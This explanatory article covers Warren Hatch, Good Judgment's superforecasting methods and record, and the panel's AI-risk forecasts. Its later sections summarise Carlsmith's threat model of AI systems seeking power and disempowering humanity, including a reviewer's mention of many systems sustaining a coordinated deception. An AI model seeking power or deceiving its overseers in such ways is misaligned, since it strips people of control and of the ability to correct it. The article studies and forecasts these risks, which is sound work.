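# Warren Hatch and Good Judgment on superforecasting and AI

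## Who is Warren Hatch, and how does superforecasting work?

Warren Hatch is the chief executive of Good Judgment Inc., a company that sells probability forecasts of political, economic and technological events. The forecasts come from superforecasters, people the company certifies for their record of high accuracy. Hatch is a superforecaster himself, and the word is the company's registered trademark. His views on AI attract interest partly because the firm's panel has made numerical estimates of AI's risks, and partly because AI systems have begun to compete with human forecasters. In *The Science and Skill of Superforecasting*, a 3 Takeaways podcast interview from the weeks after the November 2024 US election, he said people often ask him what role AI will play in forecasting.

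Hatch holds a history degree from the University of Utah, a master's in Russian and international policy studies and an Oxford doctorate in politics. He worked in finance, first at Morgan Stanley as an analyst and portfolio manager and then, according to Luckbox's *A Superforecaster Looks Ahead*, as a partner at the investment firm Catalpa Capital/McAlinden Research. According to the notes to The New Abnormal's 2026 podcast *Warren Hatch 'Superforecasting'*, he then joined a government-sponsored research project as a volunteer forecaster, became a superforecaster, and ended up running Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. Good Judgment introduces one of his talks by saying that "he wasn't an instant success". He was the firm's president before he became chief executive in October 2019.

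### The tournament

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the research project, called the Good Judgment Project. It entered a forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. Hatch links the tournament to soul-searching in those agencies after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken forecasts about Iraqi weapons.

*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions. Most questions concerned geopolitical events between a month and a year away, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The organizers picked questions for which a reasonable probability was between 10% and 90%. Each team had to forecast every open question every day, using any method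 it liked.

Tetlock and Mellers recruited thousands of online volunteers for experiments. Some forecast alone, some worked in teams, and some traded in a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so that the price works as a probability. A randomly chosen group took a training module of about an hour and forecast more accurately than untrained volunteers in all four years. At the end of each year, the researchers picked the most accurate 2% or so, named them superforecasters and put them in elite teams.

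That last step also tested whether the top scorers had just been lucky. If they had, most of them should have dropped back the next year. About 70% kept their status, and across all forecasters the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65. So some people are reliably better at forecasting than others, at least on questions of this type and length.

### From a question to a probability

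A forecast starts with a question that has a deadline and exact terms for deciding the answer. In a typical example, *At close of business on 10 December 2025, will the upper limit* (2025), Good Judgment Open asked whether the top of the Federal Reserve's target range for interest rates would be lower than, the same as or higher than it was on 29 October. Hatch considers setting the question half the work of forecasting. On 3 Takeaways he recalled an early tournament question, written by government staff, on whether construction would begin on a canal through Nicaragua. "Construction" could have meant a channel with ships in it, a road through the jungle or a golden shovel in the ground. The project never got past the golden shovel, and nobody had decided beforehand whether that counted. The firm's head of questions, who trained as an attorney, now attaches to each question what Hatch likens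 to a little contract.

The forecaster next looks for a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this the outside view. Hatch's rough figure for global economic collapses is one every twenty years, so a forecast for the coming year would start near 5%. He wants the starting number to come from history rather than the day's headlines because people tend to cling to the first number they consider. There is some evidence that this approach helps. When the project's forecasters tagged their explanations with the training principles they had used, only the use of comparison classes had a statistically significant association with greater accuracy.

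Forecasters consider the particulars of a case only after that. Hatch's favorite example is a car trip that some Washington superforecasters took through the Midwest and upstate New York in the summer of 2016. In earlier election years they had seen yard signs for both parties, but this time nearly all the signs were for one, so they changed their forecasts.

Forecasters write down their reasons, read each other's, and revise their forecasts often, usually by small amounts. In the white paper *Superforecasters*, the firm's own data scientist (Karvetski, 2021) found that superforecasters each made almost 11 forecasts per question and changed them by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Members of the public on the firm's open site made 2.8 forecasts per question and changed them by 5.9 points at a time.

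The simplest way to combine individual forecasts is to take the median. If five people give 10%, 12%, 15%, 20% and 90%, the mean is about 29% and the median is 15%. Hatch likes the median as much for social reasons as for statistical ones. A member with an eccentric view can state it without distorting the group's forecast, so nobody has a reason to pressure them to conform. In the tournament, the project's algorithms gave more weight to people with better records and then "extremized" the result, pushing it toward 0% or 100%. The reasoning was that each person has only part of the evidence, so the average is too close to 50%.

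How much aggregation helps depends on who is in the crowd. In Karvetski's data, it cut the public forecasters' error by about a quarter and the superforecasters' by about an eighth. This difference matters for the dispute over intelligence analysts, discussed below.

### Keeping score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, averaged over questions, so lower is better. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* describes two versions. One squares the error on the event alone, and the other adds up the squared errors on every possible outcome. The tournament and Karvetski's white paper use the summed version, which runs from 0 to 2.

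A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance gives a dry day 30%. The score is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if it rains and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if it stays dry. A forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way. If the forecaster says 70% on ten days and it rains on seven of them, the average score is (7 × 0.18 + 3 × 0.98) ÷ 10 = 0.42. The single-event version halves all these scores, so anyone comparing scores from different studies needs to check which version each study used.

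That forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since events she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, but she scores only slightly better than a coin flip. A good forecaster also needs resolution, the willingness to move toward 0% or 100% when the evidence justifies it. Kokotajlo calculated that a calibrated forecaster who always says 80% scores 0.32, about the middle of the tournament's field, while one who can say 93% and be right 93% of the time scores about 0.13, close to the best superforecasters. Hatch told the podcast Manifold in June 2020 that half of ordinary forecasters' estimates fall between 35% and 65%, whereas half of superforecasters' estimates are below 15% or above 85%.

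Such bold forecasts help only if they are well calibrated, and in Karvetski's figures the superforecasters' were. Their stated probabilities differed from actual frequencies by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the public. Outcomes that the public forecasters gave almost no chance happened 6.5% of the time.

Hatch finds it hard to get across that a single miss is little evidence of poor calibration. Superforecasters gave the losing side about a 70% chance of winning in both the 2016 US election and the Brexit vote, and many people concluded that they had been wrong. But events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70% should fail to happen about 30% of the time.

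### What Hatch stresses

Hatch returns most often to teamwork. On Manifold, and again in a July 2020 interview with Aviva Investors, he compared how forecasters in the tournament did alone, in markets and in teams. Those working alone did worst, and he said that some were brilliant people with a hand tied behind their back. Markets did better, and have an edge on questions a week or a month from resolving. Teams did best most of the time. He attributes their advantage over markets to incentives, since team members gain by sharing what they know, while traders gain by keeping it quiet or even by spreading falsehoods.

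In the tournament figures that Kokotajlo quotes from Tetlock, teams of superforecasters beat prediction markets by 15% to 30%, while teams of ordinary forecasters lost to them by about 20%. Hatch's ranking therefore holds for the superforecasters whose services he sells, but a company should not expect the same result from a team of its own staff.

Hatch's second ingredient is cognitive diversity, meaning different mental models, educations and working lives. When Manifold's host Steve Hsu asked whether mixing high and low IQs would help, Hatch said he had those other differences much more in mind. He compares a question to a mosaic to which each member brings different tiles, and says a team of people with the same schooling and jobs is one person "cloned multiple times". Anonymity on the platform keeps members from deferring to whoever has the highest status. Hsu's co-host raised the worry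 that a lazy member could copy the median. Hatch answered that colleagues notice quickly, and that free riders get bored and leave.

He also wants everyone who makes predictions, including pundits and fund managers, to keep score. He wants the predictions stated as numbers, because words can't be averaged or checked. By his account, President Kennedy's advisers gave the 1961 invasion of Cuba "a fair chance", meaning about 25%, but Kennedy took it to mean better than even. Hatch recommends that investors consider a Brier score alongside returns. This would expose a manager who made money in 2016 by betting that a Democratic victory would lift the stock market. Hatch calls that manager better lucky than smart, because the Democrat lost and the market rose anyway.

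Few governments use superforecasting. *Warren Hatch on Seeing the Future in the Era of COVID-19* (Hsu, 2020) records the hosts' doubt that large organizations have any incentive to adopt better forecasting. Hsu recalled that the economist Robin Hanson, a pioneer of prediction markets, had come to the cynical view that the mechanisms work but the people in charge don't want them. Hatch conceded that big organizations are late adopters and that he did not know how much the US agencies use what they paid for. He pointed to finance, energy and pharmaceuticals, where a few extra points of accuracy on questions such as whether a merger will close are worth money.

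Hatch told Aviva Investors that superforecasting works up to one or two years ahead, and that beyond this things get hazier until at some point no improvement is possible. At the time, Good Judgment was experimenting with ways around this limit, mainly by breaking a distant question into clusters of nearer-term ones.

### What the company sells

Good Judgment mainly sells access to the panel. Clients can commission forecasts on their own questions or subscribe to FutureFirst, a monitoring service that shows the panel's running probabilities and comments. The firm also trains organizations that want to make their own forecasts. In 2020 Hatch said the panel had about 150 people, all independent contractors. According to Good Judgment, 1,132 questions were live across all its platforms in 2024, of which clients and subscribers posed 151.

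Many of those were on Good Judgment Open, a free site where anyone can forecast and see their scores. Each year the firm invites the site's best performers to join the professionals, so recruitment depends on how the site scores forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) argue in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that such scores can create bad incentives. For example, if a score is relative to the crowd, a user could look better by making bad forecasts from puppet accounts.

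Averaging daily Brier scores over the days a question stays open creates a subtler flaw for questions like "will this happen by December?" The first two days of forecasts make up the whole score if the event happens on the second day, but only a small fraction of it if the event never happens and the question stays open for hundreds of days. A forecaster therefore gains by starting with a higher probability than she really believes. The tournament rewarded its volunteers under this kind of rule too.

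### How good is the record?

The cleanest result is the comparison with other research teams, because all five teams faced the same questions under the same rules and the government kept the score. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two of the firm's executives, say the project beat the four rival teams by 35% to 72%. These percentages, like most in the field, are differences in Brier score.

Karvetski's white paper extends the comparison beyond the tournament, to six years and 108 questions that ran on both the professional and the public platforms. He matched forecasts made on the same question on the same day, so neither side had later news. Superforecasters' average score was 0.166, 36% lower than the public's 0.259. After aggregation, their score was 0.146, 25% lower than the public's 0.195. The matching is careful, but the public forecasters were volunteers who on average answered fewer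 than three of the questions.

A much better-known claim is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could read classified material. David Ignatius made it public in a Washington Post column in November 2013, and nobody has established what data he had seen. People usually cite a later study for it, in which Seth Goldstein, the IARPA program manager, and colleagues compared the project with a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The analysts' market scored about 0.23 and the project's best method about 0.15 (lower is better), which is 34.7% better.

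technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, took this apart on the Effective Altruism Forum. (Arb is a research consultancy; the other two names are forum handles.) Their objection is that the two sides combined their forecasts differently. The analysts traded in a thin market, while the project used a poll that weighted people by their record and extremized the result. When the project's own volunteers traded in a market, they did about as well as the analysts did in theirs, and the plain average of the volunteers was notably worse than the analysts. Give the analysts the better algorithm, the argument runs, and much of the 30% might vanish. The researchers had also picked the winning algorithm after seeing the results, though Goldstein and colleagues answered that several others came within 2% of it.

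A reader then noticed a more basic problem, which was that the study had never compared superforecasters with analysts. The winning method drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. The firm confirmed this, and the post now has a correction.

Hatch replied under the post on 8 March 2022 that it was hard to draw conclusions when most of the research cited did not include superforecasters, and that the firm would rather combine forecasters with experts than set them against each other. The first point is fair, but it counts equally against the 30% claim. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler later gave a fuller answer. They admitted that wording on the firm's website was imprecise and said that no like-for-like data exist. They argued indirectly from the tournament's fourth year, when superforecasters had their own market and its accuracy did not differ significantly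 from that of the algorithm that had beaten the analysts the year before.

This partly answers the objection, because it suggests that superforecasters could have beaten the analysts if both groups had used prediction markets. But the inference combines results from two years with different sets of questions, and failing to find a difference between two methods is weak evidence that they are equal. The evidence does support the claim that the project's forecasters and algorithm together beat the analysts' market by about a third, though how much of that gap came from the algorithm is unknown. The analysts were also not necessarily experts on what they were forecasting; one commenter imagined a specialist on the Horn of Africa guessing the price of the ruble. In the best study that technicalities and colleagues found comparing forecasters with true subject experts, forecasters and health professionals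 performed about equally.

The firm's most recent evidence comes from forecasts of interest rates. Joel Suss, a data journalist at the Financial Times, compared the firm's panel of superforecasters with futures markets, where prices imply a probability for each possible Federal Reserve decision. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* reports his finding that the superforecasters were 30% more accurate on average in 2024-2025, and its *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes his October 2025 follow-up, in which they were still ahead. Just before the Fed's December meeting that year, Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Fed* (2025) projected that the panel would be about twice as accurate for the year as either the futures or the prediction market Polymarket if the Fed cut rates, which it did.

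Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* widened the test to 25 meetings of four central banks. Over 1,756 daily forecasts, the panel's average score was 0.135 and Polymarket's was 0.159. With each meeting weighted equally, the scores were 0.102 and 0.126. Karvetski describes Polymarket as 18% worse by the first average and 24% worse by the second. Measured as a reduction in error, as in the tournament results, the panel was 15% and 19% better.

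Traders in these markets have real money at stake, which makes the markets much harder to beat than volunteers on a public site, and the Financial Times comparison did not depend on the firm's own analysts. But the evidence covers few events. All the daily forecasts for one meeting depend on the same decision, so the 1,756 forecasts cover only 25 outcomes, and the Fed itself meets only eight times a year. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi, another prediction market, owed much of its advantage over other forecasters on the Fed to one meeting, in September 2024. One or two surprises of that size could also enlarge or erase a lead like the superforecasters'.

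## What have Good Judgment's superforecasters forecast about AI?

Good Judgment's most detailed public forecast about AI is a review of an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, a research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In his 2021 report *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, Carlsmith argued that AI systems might gain and keep power over people in ways their makers did not intend. He put the chance that this would by 2070 cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential, at about 5%.

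The firm's superforecasters reviewed the same argument and gave their own probabilities, mostly between August and October 2022. The FTX Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project. When FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, took over and paid for the review under a $231,000 contract.

Twenty-one superforecasters, 10 of them with expertise in AI, first answered alone. They then worked on a shared platform where they could challenge each other and revise their forecasts, and 12 more superforecasters joined. After another round of updates in spring 2023, the firm took the median of everyone's latest forecast. These medians summarize the panel's forecasts and are not necessarily Hatch's own view.

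### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering or political strategy. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand the world well enough to see what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith reaches his conclusion through six premises:

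1. **Timelines.** By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. **Incentives.** There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. **Alignment difficulty.** Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. **High-impact failures.** Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion.
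5. **Disempowerment.** The problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe.** That loss will amount to an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad restates the premises as unconditional claims, which makes them easier to discuss one at a time. But Carlsmith needs the conditional versions, because only their probabilities can be multiplied to give the probability of the conclusion.

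| Premise | Panel, May 2023 | Carlsmith | Panel, multiplied so far | Carlsmith, multiplied so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 80% | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 72% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | 58% | 40% | 42% | 21% |
| High-impact failures | 25% | 65% | 10% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 40% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 95% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Overall, as stated | 1% | 5% | | |

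The panel was more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, but their estimates for the first four combined are close. The panel's figures imply about a 10% chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and Carlsmith's imply about 14%. The panel and Carlsmith disagree mostly about whether failures on that scale would grow into permanent human disempowerment. Carlsmith put the chance at 40%, and the panel's median was 5%.

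The 5% overall is also Carlsmith's original figure. By May 2022, before the superforecasters started, he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

### Why the panel's numbers don't multiply to 1%

Multiplying the panel's medians gives 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.58 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.4, or about 0.2%, a fifth of the panel's overall figure. The two figures can differ without any arithmetic mistake because the median of several people's products need not equal the product of their medians.

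Suppose three forecasters judge an argument with two steps. Ann gives the steps 80% and 10%, Bob gives them 10% and 80%, and Cal gives them 10% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, and multiplying the medians gives 1% for the conclusion. But multiplying each forecaster's own probabilities gives 8% for Ann, 8% for Bob and 1% for Cal, so the median for the conclusion is 8%. The two results differ because Ann and Bob doubt different steps.

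The gap went the other way in September 2022, when only the 21 forecasters had answered. Their medians for the six premises multiplied to about 0.9%, but their median overall estimate was 0.3%. By May 2023 the overall figure had risen to 1%, while the product of the medians had fallen to 0.2%. Some of this change may reflect the newcomers' answers rather than anyone changing their mind. The overall figure is the better guide to what the panel believed about the conclusion, because the forecasters were asked about it directly.

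The median also obscures how widely the forecasts varied. Five of the original 21 superforecasters gave 5% or more, at least as high as Carlsmith's estimate in his original report. The highest clear answer was 15%, one person gave exactly zero, and another wrote "20% or around 0". Among the 18 who gave a single number, the mean was about 2.6%, roughly ten times the median. Hatch prefers medians, but the higher forecasts may also matter to readers when the risk is a small chance of an enormous loss.

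### Do arguments with many steps bias the answer?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, and some of Carlsmith's other earlier reviewers thought that the six-step structure itself pushed estimates down. People are reluctant to give very high probabilities, and multiplying several together compounds their caution. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can't give the conclusion of a six-premise argument more than 53%, however strong the evidence.

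People may also fail to assume the earlier premises are true when they judge a later one. If a forecaster's doubts about the timeline lower her estimate for disempowerment, multiplying her estimates counts those doubts twice.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report before the superforecasters did, had a related complaint. He thought the premises led readers to ask whether a particular AI system would disempower humanity, when the harder task is to reach a stable state in which nobody deploys a system that would. Because many companies and governments are building AI, he thought very high probabilities of failure may be reasonable even though they feel overconfident. His own probabilities for the premises multiplied to 30%. Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state matters, but thought a broader focus on good outcomes would bring in too many other issues, such as deliberate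 misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI.

The superforecasters' questionnaire therefore included an extra question on whether multiplying their answers gave a different result from estimating the risk directly. The individual figures suggest that for a few people it did. One AI expert's six answers multiply to about 0.007%, but that forecaster's overall estimate was 5%. Another's multiply to 0.4%, but their overall estimate was 15%. A generalist's answers multiply to 16%, higher than their overall estimate of 12%.

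The two experts likely didn't assume the earlier premises, which would explain the mismatch. The first gave only a 6% chance that the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone would be an existential catastrophe, very close to their estimate for the whole argument. But most of the other overall figures closely match the products. Those forecasters may have checked the result against their intuition and accepted it, or simply multiplied.

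Several forecasters gave extremely low probabilities, and one put the chance of high-impact failures at 0.001%, so caution about extreme numbers can't fully explain the panel's low estimate.

### AGI, and the 6% figure

For the project, the panel also forecast when AGI, defined as programs able to do any human job for $25 an hour or less, would exist. Its median probabilities in May 2023 were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. If AGI does exist by 2070, the panel put a 6% chance on humanity having gone extinct or lost most of its potential by 2200 because it lost control of AGI.

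The 6% is compatible with the much lower 1% for Carlsmith's argument. The 6% applies only if AGI arrives by 2070, and multiplying it by the 40% chance of that gives 2.4%. It also covers the period to 2200, so the 1% could be the part of the risk that falls before 2070, with the other 1.4 points spread over the following 130 years. The AGI question also counts any loss of control, whether or not it follows Carlsmith's six steps. The multiplied figure of 0.2% is harder to reconcile with the 6%, because more than nine-tenths of the risk would then have to come after 2070 or in some other way.

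More strangely, the superforecasters gave an 80% chance that Carlsmith's power-capable systems would be feasible by 2070, but a 40% chance that AGI would exist by then. The AGI definition is more demanding because it requires existing programs that can do every job at a set price, whereas Carlsmith's systems need only be feasible and excel at some important tasks. Carlsmith accepted that the two figures were technically compatible but questioned whether the definitions differ enough to explain so large a gap.

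All these forecasts were made within a few months of GPT-4's release, and AI has advanced a great deal since. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives some idea of how opinion has moved. The institute is a separate research non-profit that surveys its own panel, and Tetlock is its chief scientist. Superforecasters most often expected AI to be the "technology of the decade" in the first round, and the "technology of the century" by the eighth. The average moved less, from 7.50 to 7.89 on the survey's scale of impact.

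### Experts and generalists

The AI experts and the generalists gave similar overall estimates when they worked alone in 2022, but reached them in different ways. The medians below come from their individual answers.

| Premise | AI experts | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 75% | 60% |
| Incentives | 89.5% | 82% |
| Alignment difficulty | 65% | 40% |
| High-impact failures | 13.5% | 40% |
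| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 10% |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Overall, as stated | 0.15% | 0.35% |

(Three generalists gave no single number for the overall risk, so their last figure is the median of eight answers.)

The experts thought that aligning these systems would be harder than the generalists did, but they were much less worried about high-impact failures. One expert put alignment difficulty at 100% and the chance of such failures at 0.001%. That expert must expect people to keep badly flawed systems out of dangerous roles, or to contain the harm when they don't. There were only ten experts, and their answers on high-impact failures ranged from 0.001% to 80%, so the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Four of the experts declined to make their reviews public, including two whose overall estimates were 5% or more.

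Carlsmith's earlier reviewers, mostly academics and AI researchers, gave the main reasons for assigning low probabilities to the fourth and fifth premises. One anonymous reviewer, who put high-impact failures at 10%, expected "warning shots", smaller accidents that prompt people to fix the problem before a large one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who put disempowerment at 20%, thought people could correct a misbehaving system fairly easily unless AI improved very suddenly or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. He expected power to be spread among many actors, and people to have cybersecurity, control over computing hardware and help from other AI systems. Thorstad, who put disempowerment at 0.5%, doubted that the loss of power would be permanent.

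Two reviewers who gave very high estimates disputed the same optimism about warning shots. Kokotajlo, who wrote the 2019 account of the Good Judgment Project's methods, assigned a probability of 95% to disempowerment and 65% to the whole argument. He thought there were many ways that useful warnings might never come. Soares put the overall risk above 77%. He argued that only a narrow range of AI systems would be capable enough to do enormous damage but still weak enough for people to correct, and he expected governments and companies to respond badly even if they got a warning.

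So the main question is whether the first serious failures will be survivable and whether people will learn enough from them. The panel's 5% implies that it is quite confident of both. The superforecasters' records show that they can weigh evidence about elections and interest rates, but include little like this question.

The answers on the last premise are also odd given that forecasters had to assume that nearly all of humanity had permanently lost power. Eight of the eleven generalists put the chance that this would be an existential catastrophe at 75% or more, while six of the ten experts put it at 20% or less. Some may have thought that a world run by AI could still be good, which is philosophically defensible. Others may have misread the question. Superforecasting normally depends on questions with what Hatch calls a little contract attached, but *Alignment report reviewer questions*,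 the standard questionnaire for Carlsmith's reviewers, warns that some of its claims are "imprecisely operationalized". One expert submitted two complete sets of forecasts because "strategic awareness", one of the three properties of Carlsmith's systems, could mean two things.

### Carlsmith's reply

When the results came out in October 2023, Carlsmith lowered his estimate of the risk somewhat but did not move far toward the panel's. The written arguments in the reviews had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to defer to the numbers alone, especially on long-term questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did.

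He was even less inclined to defer on the sixth premise, because whether permanent disempowerment is a catastrophe is largely an ethical question. But dropping that premise still leaves a tenfold gap on a question that is mostly empirical. Multiplying the probabilities of the first five premises gives about 0.5% for the panel and 5.4% for Carlsmith.

Carlsmith himself gave a reason to take the panel's numbers more seriously than its arguments. Both sides considered mostly the same points but weighed them differently. He noted that good forecasters may be better at this weighing, and that it is hard to convey in a written review. If so, unpersuasive reviews are weaker evidence against the panel than they first appear.

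He also accepted that the superforecasters' lower numbers should reduce his estimate if higher numbers would have raised it. How much depends on how surprising the numbers were, and he thought he would have expected them to be lower than his. He made the same point about economists and financial markets, which don't seem to expect AI to cause explosive growth. This evidence, together with the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters also gave low estimates, made him somewhat more skeptical of his own view.

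### Public questions since 2023

Few of the panel's later forecasts about AI are public, because the firm sells its running probabilities through FutureFirst. Most of the dated AI questions with visible probabilities are on Good Judgment Open, where the forecasts come from the public rather than from superforecasters.

Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024) asked in December 2024 which company would lead Chatbot Arena in mid-November 2025. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between competing answers. OpenAI led when the question opened, and Google led when it closed. The crowd's final forecast gave Google a 93% chance, but Google had been on top for weeks by then, which made the forecast easier.

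The scores suggest that the crowd did much worse earlier in the year. The best forecaster's relative Brier score was −0.52, meaning their average Brier score was 0.52 lower than the typical participant's. Brier scores can't be negative, so the typical participant must have averaged at least 0.52, which is worse than the 0.50 someone would have scored by splitting their probability evenly between Google and OpenAI every day. Only 67 people took part, compared with an average of 159 for questions open for a similar time.

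The crowd was less certain about the following year. In January 2026, Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025) gave Google a 41% chance of leading the same leaderboard in November 2026, with OpenAI at 20%, xAI at 14%, Anthropic at 13% and Chinese organizations at 10%. Google's chance had fallen 12 percentage points in a month, and OpenAI's had risen 11.

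Good Judgment Open also has questions about the business of AI. *Will shares of Anthropic trade publicly before 1 January 2027?* (2025) opened in December 2025, and the crowd's early forecast leaned slightly the right way, at 59% yes. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

OpenAI backed a California ballot measure on the safety of AI companion chatbots. In early February 2026, the crowd on Good Judgment Open's *In 2026, will the proponent of the [California] AI Companion Chatbot Safety* (2025) gave a 35.7% chance that the measure's supporters would collect enough signatures to make it eligible for the ballot.

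Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) is a still-open question about AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering more than 100 subjects. When the site wrote the question in February, the best score was 38.3% and the lowest answer option was "less than 40%". By November, Anthropic was reporting 74.2% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. However, that model could use tools, and the site will settle the question using the Center for AI Safety's own leaderboard.

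## How much can superforecasters tell us about distant AI risks?

Superforecasters made their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within months, like those on Good Judgment Open, so they soon learned whether they had been right. But nobody can score forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2070 or 2100 in time to act on the result, and no past event is similar enough to supply an obvious base rate.

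Even waiting until 2100 would reveal little about whose forecasts were better, because the probabilities are so small. In 2022 the median superforecaster in a large study gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. If the world faced 100 independent risks like this one, the chance that none of them would happen would be 68% if the superforecasters' figure is right and 5% if the experts' is. Researchers have only one case, and they would need something like a hundred comparable ones to tell which group was better calibrated.

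### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Both medians come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and related subjects. Over four stages, they made their own forecasts, then worked in teams to refine their forecasts and reasoning. Each team summarized its members' arguments. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, so it offered rewards for good explanations as well as for accuracy.

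Reciprocal scoring replaced accuracy as the measure for questions about the years after 2030. Participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the best predictors got the highest scores. Superforecasters did better than experts, but Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes that their whole advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who often discuss forecasts together, so they may already know each other's opinions.

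The table shows the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. A catastrophe means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| AI risk | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
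| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the risk by 2100 is almost six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and almost eight times for extinction. More than nine-tenths of the extinction risk in the superforecasters' median forecasts falls after 2050, far beyond any period over which anyone has tested their accuracy.

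Some of the disagreement is about timing. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and experts put it at 6%. For extinction by 2200, the figures were 3% and 7%. Without the AGI assumption, the experts' estimate among these respondents had been about nine times the superforecasters'. With the assumption and the later date, it was just over twice as high. Good Judgment's panel later gave 6% under similar conditions, but that figure also covered the loss of most of humanity's potential.

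The way researchers ask about tiny probabilities can greatly change the answers. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, people who gave odds, such as 1 in 1,000, put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. In the comments on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), an employee speaking personally said that the tournament's participants were probably less affected by the format, because superforecasters are used to working with probabilities and most of the experts already had considered views. But the employee added that researchers have hardly studied forecasts of very low probabilities.

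### Why so few people changed their minds

Participants spent four months in discussion and could earn money for persuading others, but the gap barely narrowed. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when their forecasts couldn't be proved wrong for decades. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

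Some participants had a simpler explanation. One complained that most superforecasters had not engaged deeply with the arguments and that people barely argued, at least in their own group. Another, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled a team of about a dozen people, mostly anonymous, whose notes seemed hastily written. Feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then this person had forgotten the details. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

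If these accounts are typical, the tournament lacked much of the teamwork that Hatch thinks makes superforecasting work, and its medians are closer to a poll of separate opinions than to a team's forecast.

More discussion might not have helped, however. In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The skeptics, mainly superforecasters, spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried experts spent a median of 31. The skeptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the experts put it at 20%. The group was small and selected for disagreement, but lack of effort can't easily explain a gap that large.

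### Scoring the short-term questions

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) shows that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, superforecasters gave the result that occurred a 7.2% chance and experts gave it 25%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the figures were 9.3% and 21.4%.

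Across these AI benchmarks and one other, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. The four results are consistent, but they are not much evidence, especially since all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models.

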